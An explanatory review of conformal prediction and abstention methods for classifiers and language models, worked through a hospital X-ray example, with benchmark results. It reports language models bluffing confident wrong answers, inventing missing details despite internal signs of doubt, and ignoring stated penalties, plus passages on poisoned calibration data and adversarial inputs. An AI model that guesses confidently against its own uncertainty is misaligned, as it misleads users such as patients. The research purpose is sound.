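The softmax response compares the five findings with each other and has no option for "none of these". If an X-ray shows a sixth disease that looks more like a collapsed lung than like any of the other four findings, "collapsed lung" can get a probability near 1.

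Confidence can also grow with distance from the training data. In a simple two-label classifier, the difference between the two raw outputs is proportional to an image's distance from the boundary between the labels. A difference of 2 gives a confidence of 88%, and a difference of 10 gives 99.995%. Many neural networks behave this way far from their training data, where their outputs become linear functions of the input, so an image unlike anything in the training set can get higher confidence than a typical one.

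Models built from decision trees have a different problem. In the benchmark, they learned to predict a building's heating needs from designs in which glass covered at most 25% of a given area. When the share rose to 40%, they kept predicting the value for 25%, with equally narrow intervals. Coverage was between 2% and 4%, and conformal calibration couldn't correct it because the errors at 25% had been small.

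In the question-answering test, unfamiliar inputs had lower confidence scores on average, but not low enough to match their error rate. Similarly, the ensemble in the benchmark usually gave wider intervals where its errors were larger, but those intervals contained the true value only 60% of the time.

### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs first

A hospital can use a separate *novelty score* that measures how much an image differs from the training data. The system abstains if this score is above one threshold, and otherwise returns a prediction set based on a second threshold. Learn then Test can certify the two thresholds together, as in the earlier CIFAR-10 example.

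The system in that example also rejected almost all of the ImageNet photographs, but this was an observation and not part of the guarantee. The calibration set contained only ordinary images, so it couldn't bound how many foreign ones the detector would accept. A detector that rejects holiday photographs may accept an X-ray from a new scanner or of a disease that the classifier has never seen. No detector that accepts most ordinary images can catch a shift in which those same images arrive with different correct labels. Testing on several foreign datasets is better than testing on one, especially if they resemble what the hospital might receive.

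Abstaining on every unfamiliar input can also discard correct answers. On four of the five unfamiliar datasets in the question-answering test, the model answered 40% to 48% of the questions correctly. Kamath and colleagues therefore argue for predicting whether the model's answer is wrong instead of whether the question is unfamiliar.

### Inputs chosen by an adversary

An adversary can choose inputs that no ordinary shift would produce. They might want the system to make a confident mistake, such as approving a fraudulent insurance claim, or to abstain on so many cases that staff may not keep up. They might also tamper with the calibration data so that the hospital sets a lax threshold.

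Smoothed conformal sets, which Gendler and colleagues proposed in 2022, protect against small alterations to an image. The system adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their scores. An alteration of limited size can then change the average by at most a known amount, so the hospital can loosen its threshold to compensate. If the sets would otherwise include findings with an average probability of at least 15%, they must include findings down to about 6% to withstand alterations half as large as the noise level, and down to about 2% for alterations as large as the noise level.

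The sets grow further because the average comes from a finite number of copies and needs its own margin of error. Yan and colleagues reported in 2024 that with this margin, the original method returned every possible label on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Their changes to the method made the sets several times smaller. The guarantee still covers only missed findings, so an adversary could cause very large sets.

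The basic guarantee holds for any classifier, so poisoned training data can't break it as long as the calibration images and new images are clean and exchangeable, though the sets get larger. Poisoned calibration data can break the guarantee, but the hospital has a simple defence if it can limit the number of altered images. If at most 20 of the 1,000 could be false, using the 921st smallest score instead of the 901st preserves the 90% guarantee. If 100 could be false, the sets must include all five findings. For selective risk, the bound allows 27 mistakes in 700 answers, but only 17 if someone could have hidden ten mistakes by changing labels.

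Scholten and Günnemann proposed a broader defence in 2024. They train classifiers on separate parts of the training data, calibrate on separate parts of the calibration data, and combine the results by voting. Each altered case can then affect only one part. Because every classifier and threshold depends on less data, the prediction sets tend to be larger.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2020 that abstention can protect a classifier even when an adversary may submit any input. For example, suppose patients have a disease exactly when a blood value exceeds some unknown cutoff. In the training data, the highest value without the disease is 3 and the lowest with it is 4. An adversary could submit only values between 3 and 4, where any classifier would be guessing. A system that abstains in this gap makes no mistakes. With 1,000 random training cases, it would also abstain on at most about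 0.2% of patients like those in the training data.

The general method starts with a classifier that fits the training data, then looks for another of the same type that fits about equally well but disagrees with the first on many of the new inputs. The system abstains wherever they disagree, and the search continues until it finds no more such classifiers. With n labelled training cases and n unlabelled new ones, the share of new inputs that get a wrong answer and the abstention rate on ordinary inputs are both at most about √(d/n), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension of the type of classifier.

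This result assumes that some classifier of the chosen type is right on every input. It also requires a batch of new inputs before the system answers any of them. For large neural networks, d is usually so large that the bound is useless. The limit on abstention covers only ordinary inputs, so the system may leave all of the adversary's inputs to the staff.

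## Guarantees for free-text answers from language models

Suppose the hospital also wants a language model to describe each X-ray in a few sentences. The hospital's classifier chooses among five findings, but nobody can list every possible description, so the hospital can't check each one against a threshold as it does for a prediction set. A correct description can also be worded in many ways. "A small collapse of the left lung" and "a minor left-sided pneumothorax" mean the same thing but share few words, so a person or program has to grade each calibration answer as right or wrong. Once every answer also has a confidence score, the methods for classifiers apply. The guarantee then limits how often the grader would mark answers wrong, which may differ from how often they are false.

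### Confidence scores for text

A language model writes in short pieces, or tokens, and assigns a probability to each. Multiplying these gives the *token probability* of the whole answer. Five tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.59, and fifty give 0.005, so a long answer can score badly just because it is long. The model also splits probability among different wordings of the same answer. If it gives a probability of 0.2 to each of four ways of reporting a collapsed lung, each wording looks doubtful, although the finding itself has a probability of 0.8.

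*Agreement among samples* is less sensitive to length and wording. The model answers the same question several times with some randomness, and the score is the number of other answers that match the chosen one. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, took the answer the model gives with the randomness turned off, drew ten more, and asked the same model how similar each was to the first. A version that takes less compute uses one prompt to ask how many of the ten match, then averages the possible counts, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns to them.

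*Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, groups the samples by meaning and measures how spread out they are:

H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ,

where pⱼ is the share of the samples in group j. If seven of ten descriptions report a collapsed lung, two report normal lungs and one reports fluid, H is 0.80. If all ten agree, H is 0, however they word it. The measure describes the whole batch and not the answer that the system returns. If the system returned one of the two "normal" descriptions, H would still be 0.80, but only one other sample would match it, compared with six for a collapsed lung.

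*Stated confidence* is the alternative to token probability that needs the least computation. The hospital can ask the model whether its answer is correct and use the probability of the reply "True", or ask for a percentage. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which asking the model to check itself worked less well than comparing samples. Percentages tend to be round numbers, so many answers get the same score and the hospital has few thresholds to choose from.

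Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues compared token probability with agreement using Gemini Pro, a Google model from 2023. In one dataset, Temporal Sequences, the task is to work out when a person could have visited a place from a list of sightings, and some of the model's answers are long. With thresholds at which the system answered about 8% of all questions wrongly, it abstained on 23% using token probability and on 12% using the less compute-intensive agreement score. On TriviaQA, which has factual questions with short answers, the two scores did about equally well.

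If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, that answer gets a perfect agreement score and a semantic entropy of zero. Both measures then rank it among the most reliable answers, and calibration can't correct this ranking error.

### Sets of sampled answers

*Conformal Language Modeling*, which Quach and colleagues published in 2024, replaces the list of labels with answers sampled from the model. It builds a set as follows:

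1. Sample an answer.
2. Discard it if its quality score is too low or if it is too similar to an answer already in the set.
3. Stop if a score for the whole set is high enough or the number of samples has reached a limit. Otherwise, return to step 1.

Each of the three tests has its own threshold, and Learn then Test calibrates the thresholds together. With confidence 1 − δ, the set contains at least one acceptable answer with probability at least 1 − α. Quach and colleagues tried the method on radiology reports, news summaries and TriviaQA.

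A set drawn from five possible findings can always include the right one by including all five, but if a language model doesn't know the answer, all twenty of its samples may be wrong. In that case, Learn then Test can return no thresholds, but some later methods calibrated only on questions for which sampling had produced an acceptable answer. Suppose 50 of 1,000 calibration questions have no acceptable answer among twenty samples. If the hospital drops these 50 and calibrates its sets to miss on 3% of the other 950, the sets will miss on about 8% of all questions.

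*SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) keeps the difficult questions in the calibration set. Its first step finds the smallest number of samples for which the exact binomial bound on the miss rate is at most α. With 1,000 calibration questions and both α and δ at 5%, the samples may miss on at most 38 questions. If five samples miss on 60 questions and eight miss on 36, the system draws eight. If even twenty samples, the most the hospital allows, miss on 45, the system abstains on every question at this target, because it can't identify which new questions lack an acceptable sample.

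The second step removes doubtful answers from each set. It applies conformal risk control, with its own error level β, to the 964 calibration questions that have an acceptable answer among their eight samples. If β is 10%, the filter may remove every acceptable answer for at most 95 of these questions. The combined error rate should then be at most α + β − αβ, which is 14.5% when α is 5%.

On TriviaQA with these targets, the sets for LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, contained no acceptable answer for 13.2% of the test questions. Filtering reduced the average set from 7.9 answers to 5.5. The system gave a set for every question, but users still typically had to choose among five or six answers, some of which could be wrong. In a comparison of the sampling steps with a 3% target, an earlier method, TRON, missed on more than 6% of questions with OpenChat-3.5, while SAFER stayed below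 the target.

SAFER's stated guarantee has a confidence of 1 − δ, but the proof supports this only for the first step. The second step bounds an average over calibration sets. The results are consistent with this weaker guarantee. The standard deviation across splits was 1.6 percentage points, so if the results were roughly normally distributed, the error exceeded 14.5% in about 21% of the splits for LLaMA and 31% for OpenChat. With a valid bound at 95% confidence, this would happen in about 12% of splits, because a test set as large as the calibration set adds an equal amount of sampling error. To get the stated confidence, the hospital could also use a binomial bound in the second step and divide δ between the two steps.

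### One answer or none

A patient who asks a question usually wants one answer. Three recent methods set a threshold for whether to give that answer or abstain, but their guarantees differ.

| Method | What it limits | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal abstention, main version | Wrong answers as a share of all questions | On average over calibration sets |
| Conformal abstention with a confidence bound | Wrong answers as a share of all questions | With confidence 1 − δ |
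| COIN | Wrong answers as a share of the answers given | With confidence 1 − δ |
| CIC | Wrong answers as a share of the answers given | With confidence 1 − δ |

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' method, conformal abstention, can use conformal risk control directly because a stricter threshold can't add wrong answers, so the loss never rises as the system abstains more. On Temporal Sequences, with 3,200 calibration questions, a target of 10% and the agreement score that takes less compute, Gemini Pro abstained on 11.7% of the questions. It gave wrong answers to 8.2% of all questions, or 9.3% of those it answered. These two figures are close because the model answered most of the questions.

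*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) instead bounds the selective risk. For each threshold, it computes an exact binomial bound from the number of calibration answers that pass and the number of mistakes among them. It then chooses the most lenient threshold such that the bound is at most α there and at every stricter threshold. This is fixed-sequence testing, so it can use the full δ at each threshold. With α at 11% and δ at 5%, the bound at the strictest threshold can be at most α only if at least 26 calibration answers pass, even when none of them is a mistake. Semantic entropy can make this possible, because all questions whose samples agree completely score zero, so their answers pass the strictest threshold together.

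Elsewhere, Wang and colleagues describe the rule as choosing the largest threshold whose own bound passes. Testing each threshold at the full δ isn't strict enough for this version, even if the true error always rises as the system answers more. Suppose there are ten thresholds, at which the system answers 100, 200 and so on up to 1,000 calibration questions, and the true error is just above the target at all of them. With δ at 5%, the chance that at least one passes is roughly 15%. The problem is smaller if the error rises steeply beyond the target, because then only the thresholds just past the target are likely to pass by luck.

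The confidence-interval method CIC, from Dong and Shinnou's *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026), has a similar gap. Their theorem covers K thresholds fixed before calibration, each tested at level δ/K, but their algorithm tries every calibration score as a threshold, uses the full δ each time, and keeps the most lenient one that passes. They call this fixed-sequence testing, but fixed-sequence testing stops at the first failure. Dong and Shinnou acknowledge that the exact guarantee fits a fixed list of thresholds best. A hospital that needs the guarantee should use a fixed list.

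Their experiments still show how restrictive a target can be. They used semantic entropy with ten samples per question and repeated each test over 100 random splits of the data. These are the results on TriviaQA with a 5% target and the exact binomial bound. The averages cover only the splits in which the method found a threshold.

| Model | Error if it always answers | Error among answers | Answer rate | Highest possible answer rate | Splits with no threshold |
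|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 4.2% | 72% | 93% | 0 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 11.8% | 3.9% | 67% | 93% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 4.0% | 62% | 96% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 3.8% | 24% | 88% | 34 |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 5.7% | 30% | 87% | 99 |

The highest possible answer rate assumes a score that perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. Qwen2.5-14B made the fewest mistakes overall but answered fewer questions than LLaMA, so its semantic entropy must have separated right from wrong answers less well. Relaxing the error target to 10% raised LLaMA's answer rate to 94%. These models date from 2023 or 2024, so newer models may well answer more questions at the same target.

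Vicuna-7B got a threshold in only one of 100 splits, and its error in that split was above the target. The guarantee allows for such rare failures.

Wang and colleagues compared COIN with Conformal Alignment, which limits the false discovery rate. On TriviaQA, with LLaMA-3.1-8B and a target of 11%, COIN kept 56% of the model's correct answers and Conformal Alignment kept 35%. Wang and colleagues scored a split as zero whenever the test error exceeded the target. This penalises Conformal Alignment, which is designed to meet its target only on average.

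The scoring rule also explains an odd result in the same experiments. With Vicuna-13B and a 25% target on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, Hoeffding's bound seemed to keep 92% of the right answers and the exact bound only 79%. Hoeffding's bound is never tighter than the exact one, so it can't have allowed more answers. The exact version must have scored zero in at least 13 of the 100 splits. A valid bound with 95% confidence should produce about that many zeros when the test set is as large as the calibration set. Part of the reported advantage over Conformal Alignment therefore comes from the scoring rule, which favors methods that control error with high confidence over those that control it on average, rather than from better use of the scores.

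### Deleting doubtful claims

A long answer can be mostly right, and abstaining would discard the correct parts along with the mistakes. In 2024, Mohri and Hashimoto proposed deleting individual claims instead. Suppose the hospital's language model writes a report with five claims. Each claim's confidence score is the share of additional reports sampled from the model that support it.

| Claim | Confidence score | True? |
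|---|---|---|
| The left lung has partly collapsed | 0.95 | yes |
| The heart is a normal size | 0.90 | yes |
| There is no fluid around the lungs | 0.70 | yes |
| There is an old rib fracture | 0.55 | no |
| The collapse is larger than last month | 0.30 | yes |

The lowest threshold that removes every false claim from this report is 0.55, so the report's calibration score is 0.55. A report with no false claims has a calibration score of zero. The hospital computes this score for each of 1,000 calibration reports and takes the 901st smallest, q. In each new report, it keeps only the claims with scores above q. By exchangeability, the probability that all the remaining claims are true is at least 90%, on average over calibration sets.

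If q is 0.6, the report above keeps its first three claims and loses a true one about the growth of the collapse. If q is 0.92, only the first claim remains. If q is 0.97, the report is empty, which counts as correct because it contains no false claims. The hospital would need a threshold this high if more than a tenth of its reports contained a false claim that almost every sample repeated. The guarantee would still hold, but the radiologist would learn almost nothing from the reports.

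Wang and colleagues object in the COIN paper that filtering can remove accurate claims and leave vague answers. Mohri and Hashimoto reported better results with GPT-4 on biographies, factual questions and mathematics problems, where they could guarantee that 80% to 90% of the filtered outputs were correct while keeping most of the original text. But the share of text kept is an average, and the guarantee sets no minimum for how much of a particular answer remains. Deletion can also mislead. If the model wrote "there is a shadow on the right lung" and "the shadow is probably an artefact", deleting only the second claim would leave a true statement that might alarm a patient.

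Cherian, Gibbs and Candès responded to the objection later in 2024. They trained the confidence score to keep more claims after calibration, and they let the guaranteed probability vary with the question. For a difficult question, the system can keep more claims with, for example, a 70% probability that they are all correct, instead of deleting nearly everything to reach 90%. They also replaced the guarantee averaged over all questions with guarantees for chosen groups of questions, using the kind of varying threshold that Gibbs and colleagues had developed. A lower guarantee is more useful than an empty report if the reader notices that it is lower, so a hospital should report the guaranteed probability and the share of claims deleted along with each answer.

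The hospital can also relax the requirement that every claim be true. For example, it could allow one false claim per report and calibrate on the second-highest confidence score among each report's false claims. The report above has only one false claim, so its calibration score would fall to zero. Allowing a false claim makes sense for minor details but not for a missed collapse. Under either rule, someone has to judge about 5,000 claims to calibrate on 1,000 reports of this length.

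### When the grader makes mistakes

Most teams can't pay people to judge thousands of answers, so they use automatic graders. Some graders measure how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, and others use a second model to compare meanings. In the SAFER experiments, OpenChat-3.5 had an error rate on TriviaQA of 5.7% when the grader compared word sequences, 9.4% when it tested whether the answer and the reference implied each other, and 4.8% when another language model judged the answers. All three rates were far below the loose limit of 52.5%, but this shows little about the graders, because the theorem holds for any fixed rule that labels the answers, including a bad one.

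The effect on a bound depends on which mistakes the grader makes. Let r be the true share of wrong answers among those the system gives, u the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, and v the share of right answers that it rejects. The measured error is

m = r(1 − u) + (1 − r)v.

Suppose the system gives 700 answers and the grader marks 35 as wrong, so m is 5%. If the grader overlooks 30% of the wrong answers and never rejects a right one, 50 answers are wrong and r is 7.1%. If it also rejects 3% of the right answers, r is 3.0%. A grader that rejects right answers makes the system abstain more than it needs to, but accepting wrong ones can make the guarantee false.

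Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues therefore bound only the second kind of mistake, accepting a wrong answer. The true number of wrong answers is at most the number of answers the grader rejects plus the number of wrong answers it accepts. Raising the similarity score required for a match can only reduce the number of wrong answers accepted, so conformal risk control can set this threshold from a small sample checked by hand.

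They checked 100 answers from each dataset. On TriviaQA, a grader based on shared words made no mistakes, so grading errors add at most about 1 percentage point to the expected error rate. On Temporal Sequences, one such grader made 45 mistakes and another made 13, so they asked the language model to score the similarity instead. With a threshold on that score, four mistakes remained, so grading errors could add up to 5 points. In their main experiment, the measured share of questions with wrong answers was 8.2%, but the true share could therefore be as high as 13%, above the 10% target. Among only the questions the model answered, the error rate could be about 15%.

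These additions are also averages. If 100 checks find four mistakes, the upper bound on the addition is nearly 8 points at 90% confidence. Suppose the hospital wants to certify an error rate of at most 5% among its answers and finds no grading mistakes in 100 of them. It can then be 95% confident that the grader wrongly accepts at most 3% of its answers. To have at least 90% confidence overall, it must also show with 95% confidence that the measured error is at most about 2%. Checking a few hundred more answers by hand may be preferable to the extra abstentions that this stricter target requires.

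*Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) suggests setting the grader's threshold and the abstention threshold together from one calibration set. This could reduce the amount of labelled data needed, but people would still have to judge some of the answers, because a grader's own labels can't reveal its mistakes.

Two methods can also be hard to compare if their answers are graded differently. COIN counted an answer as right if its similarity to the reference was above 0.7, while CIC used a threshold of 0.6. With LLaMA-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, COIN kept 56% of the right answers at an error target of 11%, while CIC answered 94% of all questions at a stricter target of 10%. Differences in the confidence scores and the rule about zeros probably contributed, but the more lenient grader alone could make a 10% target much easier to meet.

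### Model judges that pass on uncertain comparisons

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2025) applies selective prediction to language models that judge which of two responses is better, so that they can abstain. The target is agreement with human judges, and the confidence score comes from *simulated annotators*. Each prompt includes one person's judgements of some earlier comparisons, and the model then judges the new one. The score is higher when the model's judgements agree more across prompts.

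The method calibrates a confidence threshold for each model by fixed-sequence testing on comparisons that people have judged. If a cheap model's confidence is above its threshold, the system uses that model's judgement. Otherwise it passes the comparison to a more expensive model, and it abstains if the last model's confidence is also too low. With confidence 1 − δ, the judgements the system returns agree with people at least at the target rate.

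Jung and colleagues tested this on part of Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on pairs of chatbot responses. When GPT-4 had to judge every comparison, it almost never reached 80% agreement with the human votes. The selective system guaranteed more than 80% agreement while judging almost 80% of the comparisons, even though it used much cheaper models such as Mistral-7B for part of the work.

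If up to a fifth of the labels could disagree with people's judgements, they would not be enough to certify a 5% error rate, because the grading mistakes could outnumber the errors that the hospital wants to limit. If the hospital dropped the comparisons without a judgement from its calibration set, it would measure the error only on cases that are easy to grade, and the result might not apply to the rest. People would have to judge that remaining fifth, which may also be the hardest.

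### Questions unlike the calibration questions

Several of these papers call their methods robust, but their tests mostly vary the amount of calibration data, not the kind of question. Dong and Shinnou reduced the calibration share from half of the data to a tenth, and between 91.9% and 92.9% of the answers were right, above the 90% target. The COIN and SAFER experiments included similar tests. These results show that the methods can work with fewer labels when the calibration and test questions come from the same collection. They provide no evidence about new topics, and Wang and colleagues say in the SAFER paper that the method would need further work to handle such a shift.

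CIC's stated assumption, exchangeability, is also too weak. Dong and Shinnou treat it as equivalent to identical distributions, but their proof uses independent draws, which the binomial bound requires. If ten of the hospital's questions concern the same patient, the model may get all ten right or all ten wrong, and the bound will be too tight. The model and its settings also have to stay the same, so a hospital that uses a model over the internet may need to recalibrate whenever the supplier updates it.

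SConU, a 2025 method from much of the same team as COIN, tests each new question before answering it. If u is the uncertainty score of the new question, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration questions with an uncertainty of at least u)/(n + 1).

A small p-value means that few calibration questions were as uncertain as the new one. With 1,000 calibration questions and a cutoff of 5%, the system treats the new question as an outlier and abstains if fewer than 50 calibration questions scored as high. If 20 did, p is 21/1,001, or 2.1%, which is below the cutoff. A second version of the test uses a different p-value.

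The basic test therefore sets an upper limit on uncertainty, and it rejects about 5% of questions even when nothing has changed. The original guarantee doesn't automatically apply to the questions that remain. If prediction sets miss on 10% of all questions and every miss is among the 95% that pass, the error rate among those that pass is about 10.5%, a small increase that is easy to allow for.

Passing the test doesn't show that the model is as accurate on a question as it was on calibration questions with similar confidence scores. In the experiment by Kamath and colleagues, answers with the same confidence score were right much less often on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. A test that compares only scores couldn't distinguish these questions. SConU can remove questions on which the model is unusually unsure, which should often reduce errors after a change of topic. To restore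 the guarantee for the questions that pass, the hospital would need labelled answers from the new topic or an assumption about how the old and new questions differ.

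## Language models that are trained or asked to say they do not know

The confidence thresholds described so far are applied outside the language model and withhold an answer after the model has written it. A model can also write "I don't know" itself, because it was trained to or because the prompt asks it to. This requires no confidence score or calibration set, but it doesn't guarantee that the error rate will stay below a target. The hospital's model might write "I don't know" for 30% of questions and still be wrong on half of the questions it answers.

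The hospital can test such a model on fresh questions and apply the exact binomial bound to its answers, as it would for any fixed rule. If the model makes too many mistakes, the hospital has no threshold to tighten, so it has to change the prompt or the training and test again on new questions.

### Why grading can reward a guess

Language models often state plausible falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call *hallucination*. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame this on how developers train and grade models.

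1. After its initial training on text, a model gives plausible wrong answers to some questions.
2. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know".
3. Under such grading, a guess has a higher expected score than an abstention.
4. Developers use these grades to choose their data, training methods and models.

**Thus:** development favours models that guess when they are unsure.

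The proof of premise 1 compares writing true statements with recognising them. Take an equal mix of true statements from the training text and random errors, and call a statement true if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the mix that this test misjudges) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of true statements. The term δ measures a weak kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of training text and the share of the model's own text that lie above the 1/|E| line.

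Suppose the training text never mentions someone's birthday, and the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the test's threshold of 1/364, so the test rejects every date, including the right one, and misclassifies half of the mix. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is also how often a random date is wrong.

For facts that follow no pattern, the error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem gives a weaker bound. In this example, it guarantees that a calibrated model has an error rate of at least about 8% with a million training examples and 18% with 100 million.

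These bounds don't make hallucination inevitable. A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, which the bound allows because the model is badly calibrated. Later training could therefore remove the errors, and the other three premises are meant to explain why it hasn't.

A review by Kalai and colleagues of ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards supports premise 2. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades on a ten-point scale. A response that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair one with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so an invented answer may still score higher than an abstention. Premise 3 follows from arithmetic, since a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average and an abstention earns none.

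Premise 4 has the least direct support. Developers publish results on these benchmarks, but Kalai and colleagues give no example of a developer building a different model because the grading changed.

### Stating a penalty in the question

Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold that the benchmark's designers choose. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

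p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p > t. A threshold of 0.75 therefore means a penalty of 3. (The 2025 preprint prints 2, but its formula gives 3.)

| Threshold t | Penalty | Expected score if p = 60% | If p = 80% | If p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

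This is Chow's rule with d = 1 − t, and some school examinations have long used similar penalties. The new suggestions are to state the penalty in the question and to add it to established benchmarks such as SWE-bench, a programming test. If the penalty is not stated, the ranking depends on which penalty the examiner chose, because a high one favors models that abstain often and a low one favors models that rarely abstain. If it is stated, one model can be best at every threshold.

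Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) concede in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the argument, that people rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a chatbot something. A model could do well on a benchmark that states the penalty and still bluff in ordinary use. They argue that without a stated penalty nobody can say how much abstention is right, because a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. That is a good reason to state the penalty in a test, but it doesn't show that a model would also abstain when unsure in conversations without one.

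Another objection is that developers could keep grading by accuracy and add a separate test for hallucination. Such tests already exist, and Kalai and colleagues answer that a good result on one can't make up for lower scores on all the benchmarks that reward guessing. They also reject calibration error as a substitute, because a model that is always wrong and states 0% confidence has a perfect calibration score.

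Better models and web search would leave fewer questions to guess at, but scoring by accuracy would still reward guessing when a search can't find the answer. A harder problem is that the proposed scoring treats every answer as right, wrong or withheld, so it has no category for a useful but imprecise reply, such as "Probably some time in autumn" to a question about a birthday.

### Accuracy and error rate can rank models in opposite orders

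Kalai and colleagues ran several models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, without telling the models how answers would be scored. They published the shares of right, wrong and withheld answers for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. For the other four models in the table, we can work out the shares to within one or two percentage points from the published scores with and without a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

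| Model | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 57% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 28% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 47% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 45% |

o4-mini's accuracy is 4.6 percentage points higher than GPT-5-mini's, but it gives 56 more wrong answers per hundred questions. GPT-5-mini therefore scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a twelfth of the reward for a right one. Frequent abstention did not make GPT-5-mini reliable, since more than half of the answers it gave were wrong.

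OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article about the 2025 preprint, gave earlier figures for what appears to be the same pair of models. GPT-5-mini answered 22% of questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and withheld an answer on 52%. For o4-mini, the figures were 24%, 75% and 1%. The order is the same, but GPT-5-mini's abstention rate differs by 11 points between the two measurements, so any single figure for a model's abstention rate should be treated with some caution. The pair is also some evidence against premise 4, because OpenAI released the more cautious model even though it was less accurate on this test.

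Claude Opus 4.5 shows a similar reversal against GPT-5 and Grok 4. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Kalai and colleagues also tested whether measuring accuracy would discourage a developer from adopting a simple check against hallucination. Each of the four larger models answered a question twice and judged whether its answers agreed. If they disagreed, the system abstained. With GPT-5, the check cut wrong answers from 44% to 14% of questions and right answers from 49% to 42%. Accuracy fell for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check. When the question included the scoring rule, the check raised every model's score at every penalty. With no penalty, it chose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

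### Questions that have no answer

Every SimpleQA question has an answer, whereas AbstentionBench tests models on questions that nobody could answer as asked. Kirichenko and colleagues assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including questions with false premises, missing details or answers that have changed since the model's training. They made some mathematics and science problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question, including the numbers needed to solve it.

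AbstentionBench tested 20 models and measured their *recall*, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Another language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Average recall was about the same for Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

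Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models that had extra training in step-by-step reasoning with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models. These models often invented the missing details and gave a definite answer, even when they had expressed doubt in their written reasoning. Letting them reason at greater length raised their accuracy on answerable questions but generally reduced abstention further. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models have internal signs that a problem has no solution but don't abstain in response.

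The incentive to guess could explain this result more directly than leaderboards do. Training in reasoning usually rewards final answers that a program can verify, so a model earns no reward for abstaining during training. Kirichenko and colleagues tested a series of models after each stage of training and found that the stage with such rewards reduced abstention.

Reasoning doesn't always make models abstain less. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) reports that the company's early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, left more questions unattempted than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o did. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini both reason before answering, yet their abstention rates differ by 60 percentage points. Abstention probably depends more on what the developer rewards during training than on whether the model reasons. Not knowing a fact may also be a different problem for a model from being asked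 a question that leaves out a necessary detail.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that models abstained more often when given a carefully written system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model, but they doubt that such a prompt fixes the underlying weakness. A model that never answers would get a perfect score on recall alone, but they report that models seldom abstained on questions they should have answered.

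### Do models respond to the size of a penalty?

Penalty-based scoring can test judgement only if models adjust to the penalty. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined this with a test called RiskEval, which varied the penalty stated in the prompt from 0.1 to 100 without changing the models. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions, and from two easier sets on science and school mathematics. A model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 91% when the penalty is 10, and above 99% when it is 100.

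Abstention hardly changed as the penalty for wrong answers rose. On HLE with penalties of at least 10, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67%, but it answered so often that it made the best choice given its stated confidence only 26% of the time. An explicit instruction to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then applied the rule outside the model, withholding every answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold. On a scale where never answering scores 0, GPT-5-mini rose from −0.54 to −0.09 and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.52 to −0.17. All ten models improved, but all still scored worse than if they had never answered. Their stated confidence was too high for the rule to work well. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 89% and differed from its accuracy by about 50 points on average.

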